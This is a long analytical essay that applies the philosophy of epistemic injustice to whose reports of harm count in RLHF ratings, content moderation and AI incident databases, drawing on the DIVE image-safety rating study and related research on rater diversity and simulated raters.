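# Whose reports of harm count in AI feedback and incident data

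## Epistemic injustice and the three routes by which harm is reported

Epistemic injustice is a wrong that someone suffers as a knower, for example when others disbelieve or ignore what that person knows. The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the idea its standard form in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, and it has since spread well beyond philosophy. It bears on AI because developers, platforms and regulators learn about much of the harm that AI systems do from the people who encounter it. Those people have three main ways to report it. They can rate a model's outputs, flag posts on a platform and appeal its moderation decisions, or try to get an event into a public record of AI incidents.

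On every route, some reports become data and others are left out. Leaving a report out may wrong the person who made it, but it may also be harmless or even right, since some reports are mistaken and a few are malicious. Philosophers have worked out most of the distinctions needed to tell these cases apart, largely using examples unrelated to computers.

### Disbelief

Fricker's central example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, an all-white jury tries Tom Robinson, a young black man, for the rape of a young white woman, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer proves that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and a childhood accident has disabled Robinson's left arm. Under cross-examination, Robinson says he used to do odd jobs for her without pay because he "felt right sorry for her". This ruins his defence, since white people in that courtroom find it unacceptable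 for a black man to pity a white woman, and the jury convicts him. In *Testimonial Injustice*, the opening chapter of her book, Fricker (2007) insists that racial prejudice has distorted the jurors' judgment of the evidence so that they really do find Robinson guilty, rather than convicting him while secretly believing him.

She calls this testimonial injustice, which occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the evidence warrants. In her central case, the prejudice concerns the speaker's identity and the injustice is systematic, because the same prejudice affects the speaker in work, schooling, the law and the rest of life, as it does Robinson. Testimonial injustice can also be incidental, and the prejudice need not concern the speaker's identity. Fricker imagines the referees of a science journal who have a dogmatic dislike of one research method and mark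 down every paper that uses it. The scientists suffer a real injustice, perhaps one that ruins their careers, but the prejudice does not affect them outside the journal. An editor who screens submissions to a database is more like those referees than like the jury.

The definition deliberately excludes innocent and careless mistakes. In another of Fricker's examples, an ethicist looks up an academic online, finds his name under medical sciences, takes him for a doctor and so discounts what he says about moral philosophy. The academic is in fact an ethicist too. He receives less credibility than he deserves, but Fricker holds that he suffers no injustice, because the mistake was innocent. She takes the same view even if the web search was hopelessly careless, because carelessness is an intellectual fault, and on her account only something ethically bad in the hearer turns a misjudgment into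 an injustice. It follows that a moderator who misreads a post after glancing at it for a few seconds does its author no testimonial injustice, however much the author loses by it.

### Missing concepts and refused ones

Unlike Robinson, Carmita Wood could not say what had happened to her, at least not in terms that an official would accept. In the early 1970s she worked in a nuclear studies laboratory at Cornell University, where a professor harassed her until she quit and applied for unemployment insurance. The feminist writer Susan Brownmiller, quoted in a BroadAgenda article on coercive control, describes Wood as "at a loss" when the claims investigator asked why she had left after eight years. Pressed to fill in the blank on the form, Wood said her reasons were personal, and the claim failed. According to McGlynn's *Epistemic Injustice*, a survey of the field, a group that included the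 lawyers for her appeal then met to find a name for this kind of behaviour, and one of the women, Lin Farley, proposed "sexual harassment".

Fricker uses the case to introduce hermeneutical injustice, which people suffer when they cannot understand or communicate an experience because unequal power has kept shared concepts for it from developing. Women had little part in journalism, law, politics and academic life, where most of a society's public vocabulary comes from, so there was no word for what Wood had experienced. Fricker holds that this sort of injustice is purely structural and has no perpetrator.

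Some critics think the story makes the victims seem more bewildered than they were, and McGlynn lists Mason and Berenstain among those who dispute Fricker's reading. Kristie Dotson, a philosopher who works on Black feminist thought, describes a different failure, in which people have good concepts for what happens to them but their audience declines to use them. Fricker gives the example of someone with an illness that affects social behaviour and that nobody has yet named, which she considers bad luck. On McGlynn's account, Dotson replies that the sufferers will soon develop ways to describe their symptoms, and will then meet people who do not accept the description. Dotson calls this harm contributory injustice.

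Pohlhaus (2012), in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice*, describes much the same thing but focuses on the people who refuse. In what she calls wilful hermeneutical ignorance, people in dominant positions will not acknowledge tools for understanding the world that people in marginal positions have built from their own experience. She finds it in Tom Robinson's trial, alongside the disbelief. Whether these are new kinds of injustice or varieties of Fricker's is partly a matter of classification, and McGlynn prefers to treat Pohlhaus's as a hermeneutical injustice that does have culprits. For anyone who runs a form or a database, the practical difference is that Wood's investigator had no better category to adopt, whereas in Dotson's case some people already use a better category and those in charge could adopt it now.

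Dotson also named testimonial smothering. The Feminist Wire quotes her definition as "the truncating of one's own testimony" so that it contains only what the audience has shown it can competently receive. Warman (2021), in *Testimonial smothering and domestic violence disclosure in clinical contexts*, suggests that this helps explain why ill people with a history of domestic violence do not mention it to their doctors. A report that someone holds back never enters the data, so a low number of complaints from a group may mean that the group suffers little harm, or that its members expect complaining to do no good.

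### From a report to a record

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model on human judgments of its outputs. A developer recruits raters, paid or volunteer, who typically see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one, following written guidelines. Engineers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. They choose the scores so that the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. (Developers now also have AI models do some of the rating, following guidelines that people write.) A rater's report that an answer is hurtful therefore has only a small effect on a score. If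 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% reject it as harmful, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in A's favour. The dissenters have narrowed the gap, but the model still learns to favour A. If the developer takes a majority vote before fitting the scores, the dissent has no effect, because the data look exactly as they would if every rater had preferred A. Combining several judgments into one label, by an average or a vote, is called aggregation.

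Platform users usually report a post by flagging it and picking a reason from a menu. Software, a human moderator or both then compare the post with the platform's rules, and the platform removes it, limits its reach or leaves it up. Automated filters also take down posts that nobody has flagged. Users who disagree with a decision to remove content, leave it up or suspend an account may be able to appeal. This route therefore carries opposite reports of harm, since one user may complain that a post hurts people and another that its removal did. A second reviewer upholds or reverses the decision, and the record that remains gives the post, the rule and the outcome. Platforms publish totals of these records and may train their filters on them, in which case the filters can repeat a mistake that nobody appealed.

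An incident database collects events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did so. The exact definition of an incident varies by database. Someone must first notice the event and connect it with an AI system, but a person refused a loan may have no way of knowing that one was involved. The affected person, a journalist or a volunteer who has read about the case then submits an account, often with a link to a published story. Editors check the account against the definition, merge it with other accounts of the same event and categorize it by features such as the type of harm and the group that suffered it. Some monitors scan the news automatically instead of relying on submissions. Researchers and officials later count the entries, so their counts omit any event that was never entered.

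AI feedback and incident data can have two kinds of skew. Rater skew is a systematic difference between the people whose judgments a developer collects or keeps and the people the system affects. Reporter skew is a systematic difference between the people whose harms are recorded and all the people who are harmed. Both can be measured without settling any question of justice.

If there is a wrong on these routes, it more probably lies in whose clicks the developer gathers and what happens to them afterwards than in reducing a report to a click. Fricker holds that the deepest harm in testimonial injustice is to treat a speaker as an object from which to read off information, as one reads a tree's age from its rings. A rating screen that takes a click and leaves no room for reasons looks a little like that, but so does an opinion poll, and few people think polls wrong their respondents. Much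 depends on the role the developer means the rater to play. McGlynn also cites half a dozen philosophers who doubt that hearers treat speakers as mere objects in every standard example of testimonial injustice.

### Rules without prejudices

Neither a majority vote nor a category scheme can hold a prejudice. Whether they can still be unjust depends on who is right in a dispute between Fricker and the political philosopher Elizabeth Anderson.

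On Fricker's 2007 account, a voting rule causes testimonial injustice only if someone's prejudice lies behind it, for example if an engineer chose the rule because he thought women raters were oversensitive. Otherwise, the outvoted raters have suffered bad luck. Hermeneutical injustice, which concerns missing concepts, needs no culprit. A list of harm categories could therefore be unjust on her view if it lacks a category because the people who needed it were excluded.

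Anderson's paper *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions* (2012) locates epistemic injustice in the rules of institutions. Christman (2012), in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson*, sets out her distinction between transactional injustice, which one person does to another, and structural injustice, which arises at the level of institutions. Anderson gives three causes of credibility deficits for which no individual need be at fault. The first is unequal access to the markers of credibility. Listeners reasonably treat schooling as a sign of knowledge, so when a society denies some groups good schools, members of those groups are unjustly believed less. The second is ethnocentrism, a preference for one's own group that is often harmless but does damage when segregation keeps groups apart. The third is the "shared reality bias", the tendency of people who mix with one another to converge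 on the same view. In her view, telling individuals to be fairer listeners will not fix any of this, because they cannot see from their own position that anything is wrong.

These ideas apply almost unchanged to feedback and incident data. A database that requires a link to a news story uses press coverage as a marker of credibility. The rule is reasonable because it keeps out made-up reports, but it also favours people whom journalists listen to. A developer who trusts raters more when they agree with other raters uses agreement as a marker of credibility. If most raters share a background, agreement partly measures that background.

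A majority vote can override a group's reports of harm even when every rater is honest and unprejudiced. If a fifth of the available raters belong to a group that a certain insult targets, and all of them but nobody else recognise it as harmful, a randomly drawn panel of five will label it "harmful" only when the group holds at least three seats. That happens on about 6% of panels, or on fewer than 1% if the group makes up a tenth of the pool. On Fricker's 2007 account, this is a misfortune. Anderson's view allows that the rule itself can be unjust, and it points to changing the rule or the pool as a remedy, since more virtuous raters would produce the same result.

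Voting also undermines Fricker's assumption that credibility is not normally scarce. She denies that it is a good to share out fairly, like wealth, because a listener who believes one speaker has no less belief left for the next. Under an aggregation rule, credibility is scarce because the weights of the votes add up to one, so whatever weight one rater gains, the others lose. José Medina, whose argument McGlynn reports, thinks that credibility is comparative even in the courtroom, where the jury's excessive trust in Mayella Ewell and the prosecutor helps to convict Robinson. Tommy Curry answers that the jurors hardly needed to believe the Ewells, since they already saw Robinson as a dangerous rapist. Curry may well be right about the novel, but his objection does not apply to weighted votes.

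There is a case for Fricker's narrower view, because without the requirement of prejudice the concept could cover every harmful misunderstanding. Dotson's account of silencing, which requires only reliable ignorance that causes harm, covers a three-year-old who fails to heed a warning about fire and burns somebody's property. Many people will object to calling that epistemic violence. An example from Ishani Maitra, which McGlynn discusses at some length, counts against the narrower view. A woman reports a rape, and a police officer dismisses her merely because her manner is shifty, without checking further. Suppose that shiftiness really is a fair sign of lying and that the officer has no prejudice. He still seems to wrong her. One can reply that the sign is not reliable among survivors of rape, or that the officer has failed in his professional duty, which is a different sort of wrong. The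 second reply does less to excuse platforms and databases than it might seem to, since they have also invited reports of harm and arguably take on some duty to look into them.

Fricker has since moved from a purely transactional idea of testimonial injustice to one that includes Anderson's structural kind, as she describes in a keynote abstract in the programme for the University of Bristol's *Understanding Epistemic Injustice* conference. The disagreement is now more about remedies. Christman accepts Anderson's case and adds that structural remedies tend to fail when the people who live under them do not share their purpose. His example is the resentment of affirmative action in the United States.

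Anderson's view is the more useful of the two for feedback and incident data, because rules are usually visible and prejudice in an individual rater or editor rarely is. But someone who calls a rule unjust on her grounds still has to show that the marker it relies on is unequally available and that this inequality is unfair.

### The credibility deficit

Both views make use of a quantity that can be written as a subtraction:

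credibility deficit = warranted credibility − credibility given

The credibility people receive is often observable, for example in how many of a group's reports the reviewers upheld or how much weight a rater's label had in the final average. The credibility they deserve is harder to establish. Fricker thinks it obvious that a hearer must match credibility to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth, but she concedes that "no precise science" governs such judgments. Lackey's *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) examines which norm to use. McGlynn counts Lackey and Katherine Hawley among the critics of Fricker's standard and adds that most writers leave the matter vague.

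The vagueness matters when we try to measure the deficit. Suppose reviewers uphold 60 of 100 complaints from one group and 40 of 100 from another. If 60 complaints from each group were sound, the second group has a deficit of 20 points. If only 40 of its complaints were sound, it has no deficit, and if 80 were sound, the deficit is 40 points. The observed figures are the same in all three cases, so we cannot tell from the gap between the groups alone how large the deficit is, or even whether there is one.

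Outside measurements can sometimes show that a dismissed report was true. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) opens its discussion with Flint, Michigan, where the city council decided in 2013 to draw its water from the polluted Flint River. Residents reported discoloured tap water that smelled of sewage, and officials repeatedly dismissed them until academic researchers found alarming levels of lead. Cases this clear are rare. The lead tests establish that the residents were right, but not how much credibility they deserved beforehand, though the colour of the water was already good reason to believe them. A speaker can be right without having deserved much credibility, and an honest speaker with misleading evidence may say something false and still suffer a credibility deficit if a racist audience dismisses the report without any grounds of its own.

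Many judgments of AI outputs cannot be checked with anything like a lead test. When raters disagree about whether an image is offensive, the offence may consist partly of how people of different backgrounds react to it, so no later test can show who was right. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as how often a second review reverses the first, or whether reviewers decide differently when they cannot see who is complaining. These measures are useful, but a reversal rate covers only the people who appealed, and a second reviewer may repeat the first one's error.

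### What philosophers have said about AI

Philosophers first studied AI by examining systems that make decisions about people. Kay and colleagues review this work, including studies of child welfare algorithms that direct suspicion at Black communities and poor single mothers, opioid risk scores that help determine what counts as addiction without the patient's input, and a prisoner who lost his chance of parole because of an error in the COMPAS risk tool and could not get his evidence heard.

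They distinguish four kinds of injustice in generative AI. In amplified testimonial injustice, a model repeats prejudiced falsehoods from its training data. They cite a January 2023 test in which the organisation NewsGuard asked ChatGPT for 100 false narratives and got 80, including the claim that bereaved parents of the Parkland school shooting were paid actors. Manipulative testimonial injustice is the deliberate version, as when users of the forum 4chan shared a guide to making racist propaganda with Microsoft's image generator. Generative hermeneutical ignorance covers misportrayal, such as when the image generator Midjourney gave Aztec warriors and Japanese feudal soldiers the same broad American grin. Their example of the fourth kind, hermeneutical access injustice, is that GPT-3.5 gave lower death tolls for the same airstrikes in Hebrew than in Arabic.

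Fricker's account fits only partly, because the wrong she describes is done by a hearer, and a chatbot that writes a slander on request has not listened to the parents and doubted them. Kay and colleagues treat the people who read the output as the hearers, adding the condition that these readers must give the machine more credibility than they give the people it discredits. The NewsGuard test did not examine whether readers do this, and the paper itself calls the test a simulation of misinformation. *A Taxonomy of Epistemic Injustice in the Context of AI and the Case for Generative Hermeneutical Erasure* (Mollema, 2025) also covers the exclusion of the global South from AI governance, and adds another kind of epistemic injustice, in which language models erode non-Western ways of making sense of the world.

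These authors write mostly about what AI systems say and decide, and much less about who gets to report that a system has done harm. Kay and colleagues touch on reporting when they say that the preferences of the raters who help fine-tune a model don't catch its cultural misreadings, and that developers may not correct these misreadings even when shown evidence of them. If they are right, fixing a system's output depends on reports of harm, so the questions of epistemic injustice raised about the output also apply to the reports.

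### Four questions

Four questions distinguish the ways a report of harm can fail, whether the report is a rating, an appeal or a database entry.

- Who could report? Some people never see the rating screen, do not know that an AI system was involved, or have no account from which to appeal. Others could report and hold back, which is where smothering belongs.
- Did those who received the report believe it? Testimonial injustice arises here, and so do innocent errors and outvoted minorities. The thing to look for is a discount: a lower weight, a rejection or a deleted label.
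- Did a category exist for it? If not, it matters whether nobody had yet found the words, as with Carmita Wood, or whether the people affected had words that the institution did not adopt.
- Did the evidence justify the discount? This is the question of warranted credibility, and usually the hardest to answer.

A measured skew can help to answer the first three questions but not the fourth. Raters paid by the task sometimes click at random, and a developer who drops their answers does them no wrong. Groups of users organise to flag an opponent's posts in bulk, and a platform that treated each flag as sincere would let them silence their opponents. Discounting even an honest person's word may be reasonable. Fricker's example is a truthful used-car salesman whose customers hesitate to believe him because of what they know about the trade.

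Complaints that no existing category fits need the same caution. Christman discusses people who ask surgeons to amputate a healthy limb because it feels foreign to them, and who say that the medical profession refuses to hear them. He takes no position on whether they are wronged by the lack of a concept for their experience or have an unusual wish that places no duty on anyone else. He argues that one cannot assume they have been unjustly excluded until their claim has been fully discussed in public. He does not dwell on the problem that this discussion can hardly take place if nobody records the claim in the meantime. An institution can partly avoid this problem by keeping the reports it doubts and noting the doubt beside them, so that someone can look again when the evidence improves.

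## Image safety ratings by raters of different backgrounds

Companies that build image generators pay people to judge whether the pictures are harmful. They often collect only three to five judgments per picture and reduce them to one label, safe or unsafe. Published tests often reduce results to two categories too. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the share of outputs that pass or fail. To learn whether raters' backgrounds affect their judgments, researchers need many ratings of each picture and some information about the people who gave them.

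*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes DIVE, a dataset of image safety ratings by raters of different backgrounds. A team at Google built it from 1,000 prompts, each paired with the image it produced. For DIVE's forerunner, DICES, 104 American raters each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, *DICES Dataset*, 2023).

The DIVE team recruited 637 raters through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. They crossed two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups to get 30 combinations, such as Black women of Generation Z, with about 21 people in each. All the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English and had at least a technical or community-college education, so the pool varies more in ethnicity than in country or schooling. Each person rated about 50 pairs,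 and each pair got about 32 ratings. Raters scored how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought other people would find it, both on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". They could also answer "unsure", skip an image, tick the kind of harm they saw and add a comment. Before the analysis, the team removed raters who seemed careless, partly by looking for inconsistent answers, though this kind of filtering has its own problems.

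The images come from Adversarial Nibbler, a public competition whose entrants looked for harmless-sounding prompts that make an image generator produce something harmful. The person who submitted each entry had judged it "unsafe", and five raters trained in safety policy ("policy raters") had also judged it. Rastogi and colleagues favoured the prompt-image pairs that most divided these six people, starting with those that split them three against three. This is a sensible way to find out where people disagree, but the results can't be used to estimate how often they disagree about ordinary images. Of the 1,000 pairs, 450 concern bias (one prompt is "a group of typical scientists"), 300 are sexually explicit and 250 are violent.

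### How far apart the groups are

When asked about harm to themselves, a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater with probability 0.57, and a woman gave a higher score than a man with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. These figures come from the Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every rating from one group with every rating from the other and counts how often the first is higher. Ties conventionally count as half, so 0.57 means that the Black rater's score is higher in 57% of pairings and lower in 43%, with ties split equally between the two. For each of race, gender and age, Rastogi and colleagues compared raters who matched on the other two and were judging images on the same topic. Between the youngest and oldest raters, the figure was only 0.503. With about 32,000 ratings, even that difference is statistically significant, but it is too small to matter.

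On the scale of 0 to 4, Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77, while women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85. These differences are modest, and someone who knew only the ethnicity of two raters could guess which of them gave the higher score only slightly more often than chance. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed the ratings with a model that estimates each rater's tendency to score high or low. Age, gender and ethnicity together explained about 9% of the variation in that tendency, so most of the difference in strictness between raters comes from other factors.

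Two groups' ratings can be close on average but far apart on particular images. If the groups agreed on nineteen out of twenty images and differed widely on the other, the average gap would be small, but a developer would still want to know about that image.

### Agreement within and between groups

A group's average can also be high because of a few very strict members. To see whether the members share a view, Rastogi and colleagues used the Group Association Index (GAI), which comes from Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*:

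GAI = agreement within the group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else

Agreement here means one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. The GAI divides agreement within a group by agreement with outsiders, because high agreement within a group may only mean that the images are easy to judge. A GAI of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with one another. Above 1, they agree more with one another and so share a view to some extent. Below 1, they agree more with outsiders. To test a value, the researchers shuffle the demographic labels among the raters many times and count how often a random group scores as high.

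In DIVE, the highest values are for Black raters of Generation Z, at 1.38 (agreement of 0.326 within the group against 0.235 with everyone else), and Black millennials, at 1.29. Only these two values and the 1.12 for Black raters as a whole remain significant after correction for the number of groups tested. The value for Black raters aged 44 and over is 1.06, which chance could explain. East Asian and Latinx raters of that age are at 0.83. The "East Asian" category also included Middle Eastern raters, which may be one reason its members agree so little with each other.

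Even 0.326 is low agreement. Young Black raters agree with one another more than they agree with the rest of the pool, but they still disagree about many of these images.

### What a panel of five would decide

Collecting 32 ratings per image would be too expensive for routine use, so Rastogi and colleagues also simulated the usual practice of collecting fewer. For a given group, such as South Asian raters, they randomly drew five of the group's ratings of an image and five from everyone outside the group. They then checked whether the group's average score was above the threshold for "unsafe" while the outsiders' average was not. They repeated the draw 100 times and kept the images that met this condition in at least half of the draws.

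The South Asian, Latinx and Black rater groups each flagged 24 to 28 bias images that the rest of the pool passed, or 5% to 6% of the 450 images. White raters passed 17 bias images that the others flagged. South Asian raters also flagged several violent and explicit images that the rest passed, and women flagged more images than men in every category.

These counts are less precise than they look because each image had only about six ratings from each ethnic group. Drawing five of those ratings a hundred times mostly reuses the same people's ratings. If most of the six raters happened to be strict, the image would count no matter how many times the draw was repeated. Shuffling the labels, as for the GAI, would show how many images would count by chance alone.

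The simulation also compares a panel drawn entirely from one group with a panel that has none of its members. Real panels are mixed, and under majority voting a little mixing achieves less than one might hope. If only one group recognises the harm, as with the insult in the earlier example, and the group makes up 13% of the pool, it wins the vote on about 1.8% of random panels of five:

10(0.13)³(0.87)² + 5(0.13)⁴(0.87) + (0.13)⁵ ≈ 0.018

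About half of all panels have no member of the group at all.

People rarely divide this neatly, so suppose that 80% of the group and 30% of everyone else find an image harmful. A panel made up only of the group would vote "harmful" 94% of the time, a panel without the group 16% of the time, and a panel drawn at random from the pool 26% of the time. Raising the group's share of the pool to a fifth, roughly each ethnic group's share in DIVE, increases the random panel's figure to only 32%. If the share stays at 13% and the panel grows to 25 people, the figure drops to 8%, because a larger panel's vote more reliably matches the majority view in the pool.

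Recruiting more varied raters therefore changes few labels as long as the majority decides. In the example, about 37% of the pool find the image harmful, so "safe" is the correct label if the developer wants to know what most people think. But a majority vote is a poor way to find out whether the image hurts the people it depicts, and Anderson thinks this sort of rule can be unjust even when no one is prejudiced. Averaging the scores, as the DIVE simulation does, preserves more of the minority's objection because a few very high scores can lift the average over the threshold.

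### Trained raters and automated classifiers

Rastogi and colleagues also compared the varied pool's verdict with the policy raters' majority vote and with two automated classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. To get the pool's verdict, they took the higher of each person's two harm scores, then the most common of those values.

The policy raters and both classifiers missed many of the bias images that the pool found harmful. The number depends on the score required to call an image harmful, so the paper plots the miss rates as curves. The policy raters and LlavaGuard missed fewer of the explicit and violent images, while ShieldGemma missed fewer of the explicit ones only. The policy raters and both classifiers all passed 307 of the 450 bias images (68%), 115 of the 300 explicit ones (38%) and 87 of the 250 violent ones (35%). All three flagged just 16 bias images, compared with 51 explicit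 ones. An image that all three passed is a miss only if the pool flagged it.

The choice of images makes the policy raters look worse at spotting unsafe images than they are. By majority vote, they called 24% of the DIVE images unsafe. Across the whole competition, they called about 53% unsafe, based on the vote counts in the paper's appendix. Most of the difference comes from images that all five policy raters flagged. The selection left out most of these images, and the varied pool would probably have flagged them too.

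The comparison also cannot show why the policy raters and the pool differ. The team had no information about the policy raters' age, gender or ethnicity, so nobody can separate the effect of their training from that of their backgrounds. The tasks also differed, because the policy raters applied written guidelines while the pool gave personal opinions. On bias images, Black raters agreed with the policy raters more than other groups did, which would be unexpected if the policy raters simply shared a White outlook.

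### Harm to oneself and harm to others

The paper calls these misses "false negatives", which treats the pool as the standard. No independent measure, like the lead tests in Flint, exists to confirm that choice. The two harm questions help a little, because answering them takes different kinds of knowledge. A rater who says that an image is harmful to her is reporting her own reaction. Outsiders can doubt her sincerity or attention, but are otherwise poorly placed to correct her. A rater who says that other people would find the image harmful is predicting their reactions, and she could be wrong.

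The groups differ less when they predict harm to others than when they rate harm to themselves. The probability that a Black rater scores higher than a White rater is 0.57 for harm to themselves and 0.53 for harm to others. For women compared with men, the figures are 0.55 and 0.52. A rough check is to compare these predictions with raters' average score for harm to themselves, about 0.96. Every group's average prediction for others was higher, between 1.15 and 1.36. The question did not specify which others it meant. If it meant the typical rater, every group overestimated, and White raters came closest at 1.15. If it meant the people most likely to be hurt, White raters slightly underestimated, since Black raters scored harm to themselves at 1.20.

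In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the gap between the two scores. They used the same 637 raters and images as DIVE, so their study is not an independent check on it. After they excluded "unsure" answers, the gap was 0.34 points for White raters and 0.14 for Black raters, and 0.36 for men and 0.22 for women. One possible reason for these differences is that women and non-White raters were looking at more images of people like themselves. To test this, the team removed the 350 explicit or gender-related images, and the difference between women and men fell from 0.155 to 0.140. They then removed the 200 images about race and nationality, and the difference between White and non-White raters rose from 0.071 to 0.074.

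This result counts against the simplest argument for diverse raters, which is that members of a group notice harms to their own group that others overlook. If that were the main cause, removing the images of the group should have changed the pattern. Instead, women in the study seem to have been more sensitive to harmful images of every kind. Their experience may also explain this, but that can't be confirmed from these data.

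In one case, the prompt involved the n-word, and every Black rater judged the resulting image safe while everyone else judged it unsafe. A developer who gave Black raters, the targeted group, the final say would have to pass this image. Giving targeted groups more weight therefore doesn't always mean flagging more images, even if it often does.

The raters' 5,372 comments show sources of disagreement that have little to do with background. Some raters took technical glitches for signs of harm. One described a distorted face as "indicative of pain", while another wrote of a different picture that the man "just has a bit of a distorted face". Others judged the prompt as well as the image, although the instructions told them to concentrate on the image. Scores alone would not have shown this, so letting raters comment partly addresses Fricker's worry about treating people as sources of data.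 It does so unevenly, because a third of the raters left no comments and 14% left more than 20 each.

### Country and culture

Every DIVE rater lived in one of two rich English-speaking countries, so the study gives little evidence of how people elsewhere would judge the images. Saakyan and colleagues looked for safety datasets that record both raters' demographics and where they come from, and found only eight, including DIVE and a larger version of DICES. They placed the raters on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses values surveys to place countries on two scales, from traditional to secular and from emphasizing survival to emphasizing self-expression. For DIVE, they could use the raters' country of birth.

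In six of the eight datasets, a rater's cultural zone helped predict the ratings even after the model accounted for demographics. DIVE was one of the two exceptions (p = 0.58), perhaps because its raters lived in the same country or because ethnicity already provides much of the information about birthplace.

Saakyan and colleagues then divided the map into four quadrants and looked for items that raters in only one quadrant would call unsafe. They found 123 among the 887 DIVE images they could test (13.9%), and rates of about 11% to 13% in the other large datasets. Of the 123, 85 were unsafe only to raters from countries with traditional, survival-oriented values. The 13.9% rate is surprising because culture adds nothing to the overall prediction for DIVE. The likely reason is that the method sets a low bar. It counts any score above "completely safe" as a vote for "unsafe" and accepts a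 quadrant with only three raters. If two of the three give an image a score of 1, the formula gives a 0.69 probability that most of their quadrant finds it unsafe, and the image qualifies as long as the other quadrants look fairly safe. Raising the cut-off for the combined probability from the paper's usual 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the overall rate to about 3%. That is still many images in a large collection, but the figure of roughly 10% in the paper's abstract is closer to an upper estimate.

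### Simulated raters

Rating 1,000 images cost more than $14,000, at $22.50 for each of the 637 raters. Rastogi and colleagues tested a cheaper substitute, a small version of Google's Gemma language model. They gave it the image and the rating task, told it to take the perspective of, for example, an Asian woman of Generation X, and compared its scores with those of the real group. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two lists put the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. It averaged 0.23 with the demographic instruction and 0.02 without it. Adding examples of ratings to the prompt made no real difference.

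The jump in correlation from 0.02 to 0.23 may come from how the prompts explain the scale, rather than from the model having learned how the groups differ. The demographic prompt explains that 0 means safe and 4 means very unsafe, whereas the plain prompt asks for a score between 0 and 4 without saying which end is which. The correlation is also similar for every group, between 0.22 and 0.25. A better test would keep the rest of the wording fixed and check whether describing a group brings the model's ratings closer to that group's.

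*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) reports such a test on text, using 23 open-weight models and ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. With no demographic description, most models were closer to White raters than to Black or Asian ones, and across the three tasks all were closest to raters with a college degree. (*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) reports a similar skew in content moderation, where on three of four datasets the models aligned least with young men from sub-Saharan Africa.) Adding a description improved the match for base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, but worsened it on offensiveness for instruction-tuned models, the kind people use. Telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black rater moved its offensiveness ratings away from those of Black raters by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to moving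 about 30% of its answers one step further away.

The descriptions seem to trigger a stereotype in the models. Black raters found the texts more offensive than average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but describing the rater as Black raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but describing the rater as a woman raised the scores by 0.039. Saakyan and colleagues had little more success with cultural quadrants. On the dataset that covers all four, neither fine-tuned nor prompted models did reliably better than labeling everything unsafe. Fine-tuned models were somewhat better at identifying the texts on which cultures disagree, which a developer could then send to human raters.

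Simulating raters also attributes judgments to Black women that no Black woman gave. If the models exaggerate, Black women may later seem to have complained too much. Outvoting does not create this problem, because an outvoted rater did make a report, and anyone who keeps the individual ratings can go back to it.

One alternative is to train a model on a community's own ratings. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), researchers worked with three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States. After consulting members, a representative of each organisation rated up to 300 generated images for how well they portrayed the community, and the researchers trained a separate scoring model on each representative's ratings. On new images, the rank correlations between the models' scores and the representatives' ratings were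 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50, compared with about zero for the same model without this training. The best existing measure had a lower correlation in all three cases, but the differences were not statistically significant.

The researchers borrow from Steve Coyne the idea that a rater can have authority to speak for a group, rather than supplying evidence for someone else to weigh. This makes clear who decides and prevents outsiders from outvoting the community. But the ratings no longer include the views of members who disagree with their representative, and there will be many such members if disability communities resemble the groups in DIVE.

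## Dropping inconsistent or dissenting raters from harm data

Before comparing any groups, DIVE dropped the raters who seemed careless. Developers who train models on human ratings often drop such raters too. But they have to infer carelessness from the ratings, and a rating that looks careless may come from someone who paid attention and disagreed.

### How developers choose whom to trust

Most checks compare a rater's answers with somebody else's. In a screening test, candidates rate a small set of examples before any paid work, and the developer hires those who do well. Later, the developer can mix in items that its staff have already answered correctly (gold answers) and drop raters who miss too many. It can also compare raters with one another and drop those who are often in the minority.

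OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes an early and influential procedure for screening raters. Coyne (2026) examines it in detail in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Candidates flagged sensitive speech in a small set of prompts, ranked model outputs, and wrote answers to sensitive prompts for the researchers to grade. The researchers used a "soft" cut-off and generally rejected people who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. They also asked candidates how well they could recognise speech that was sensitive for different groups. They acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences".

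In the same year, by contrast, Anthropic let its raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their writing and did not filter them by agreement, although it banned a few whose work was very poor.

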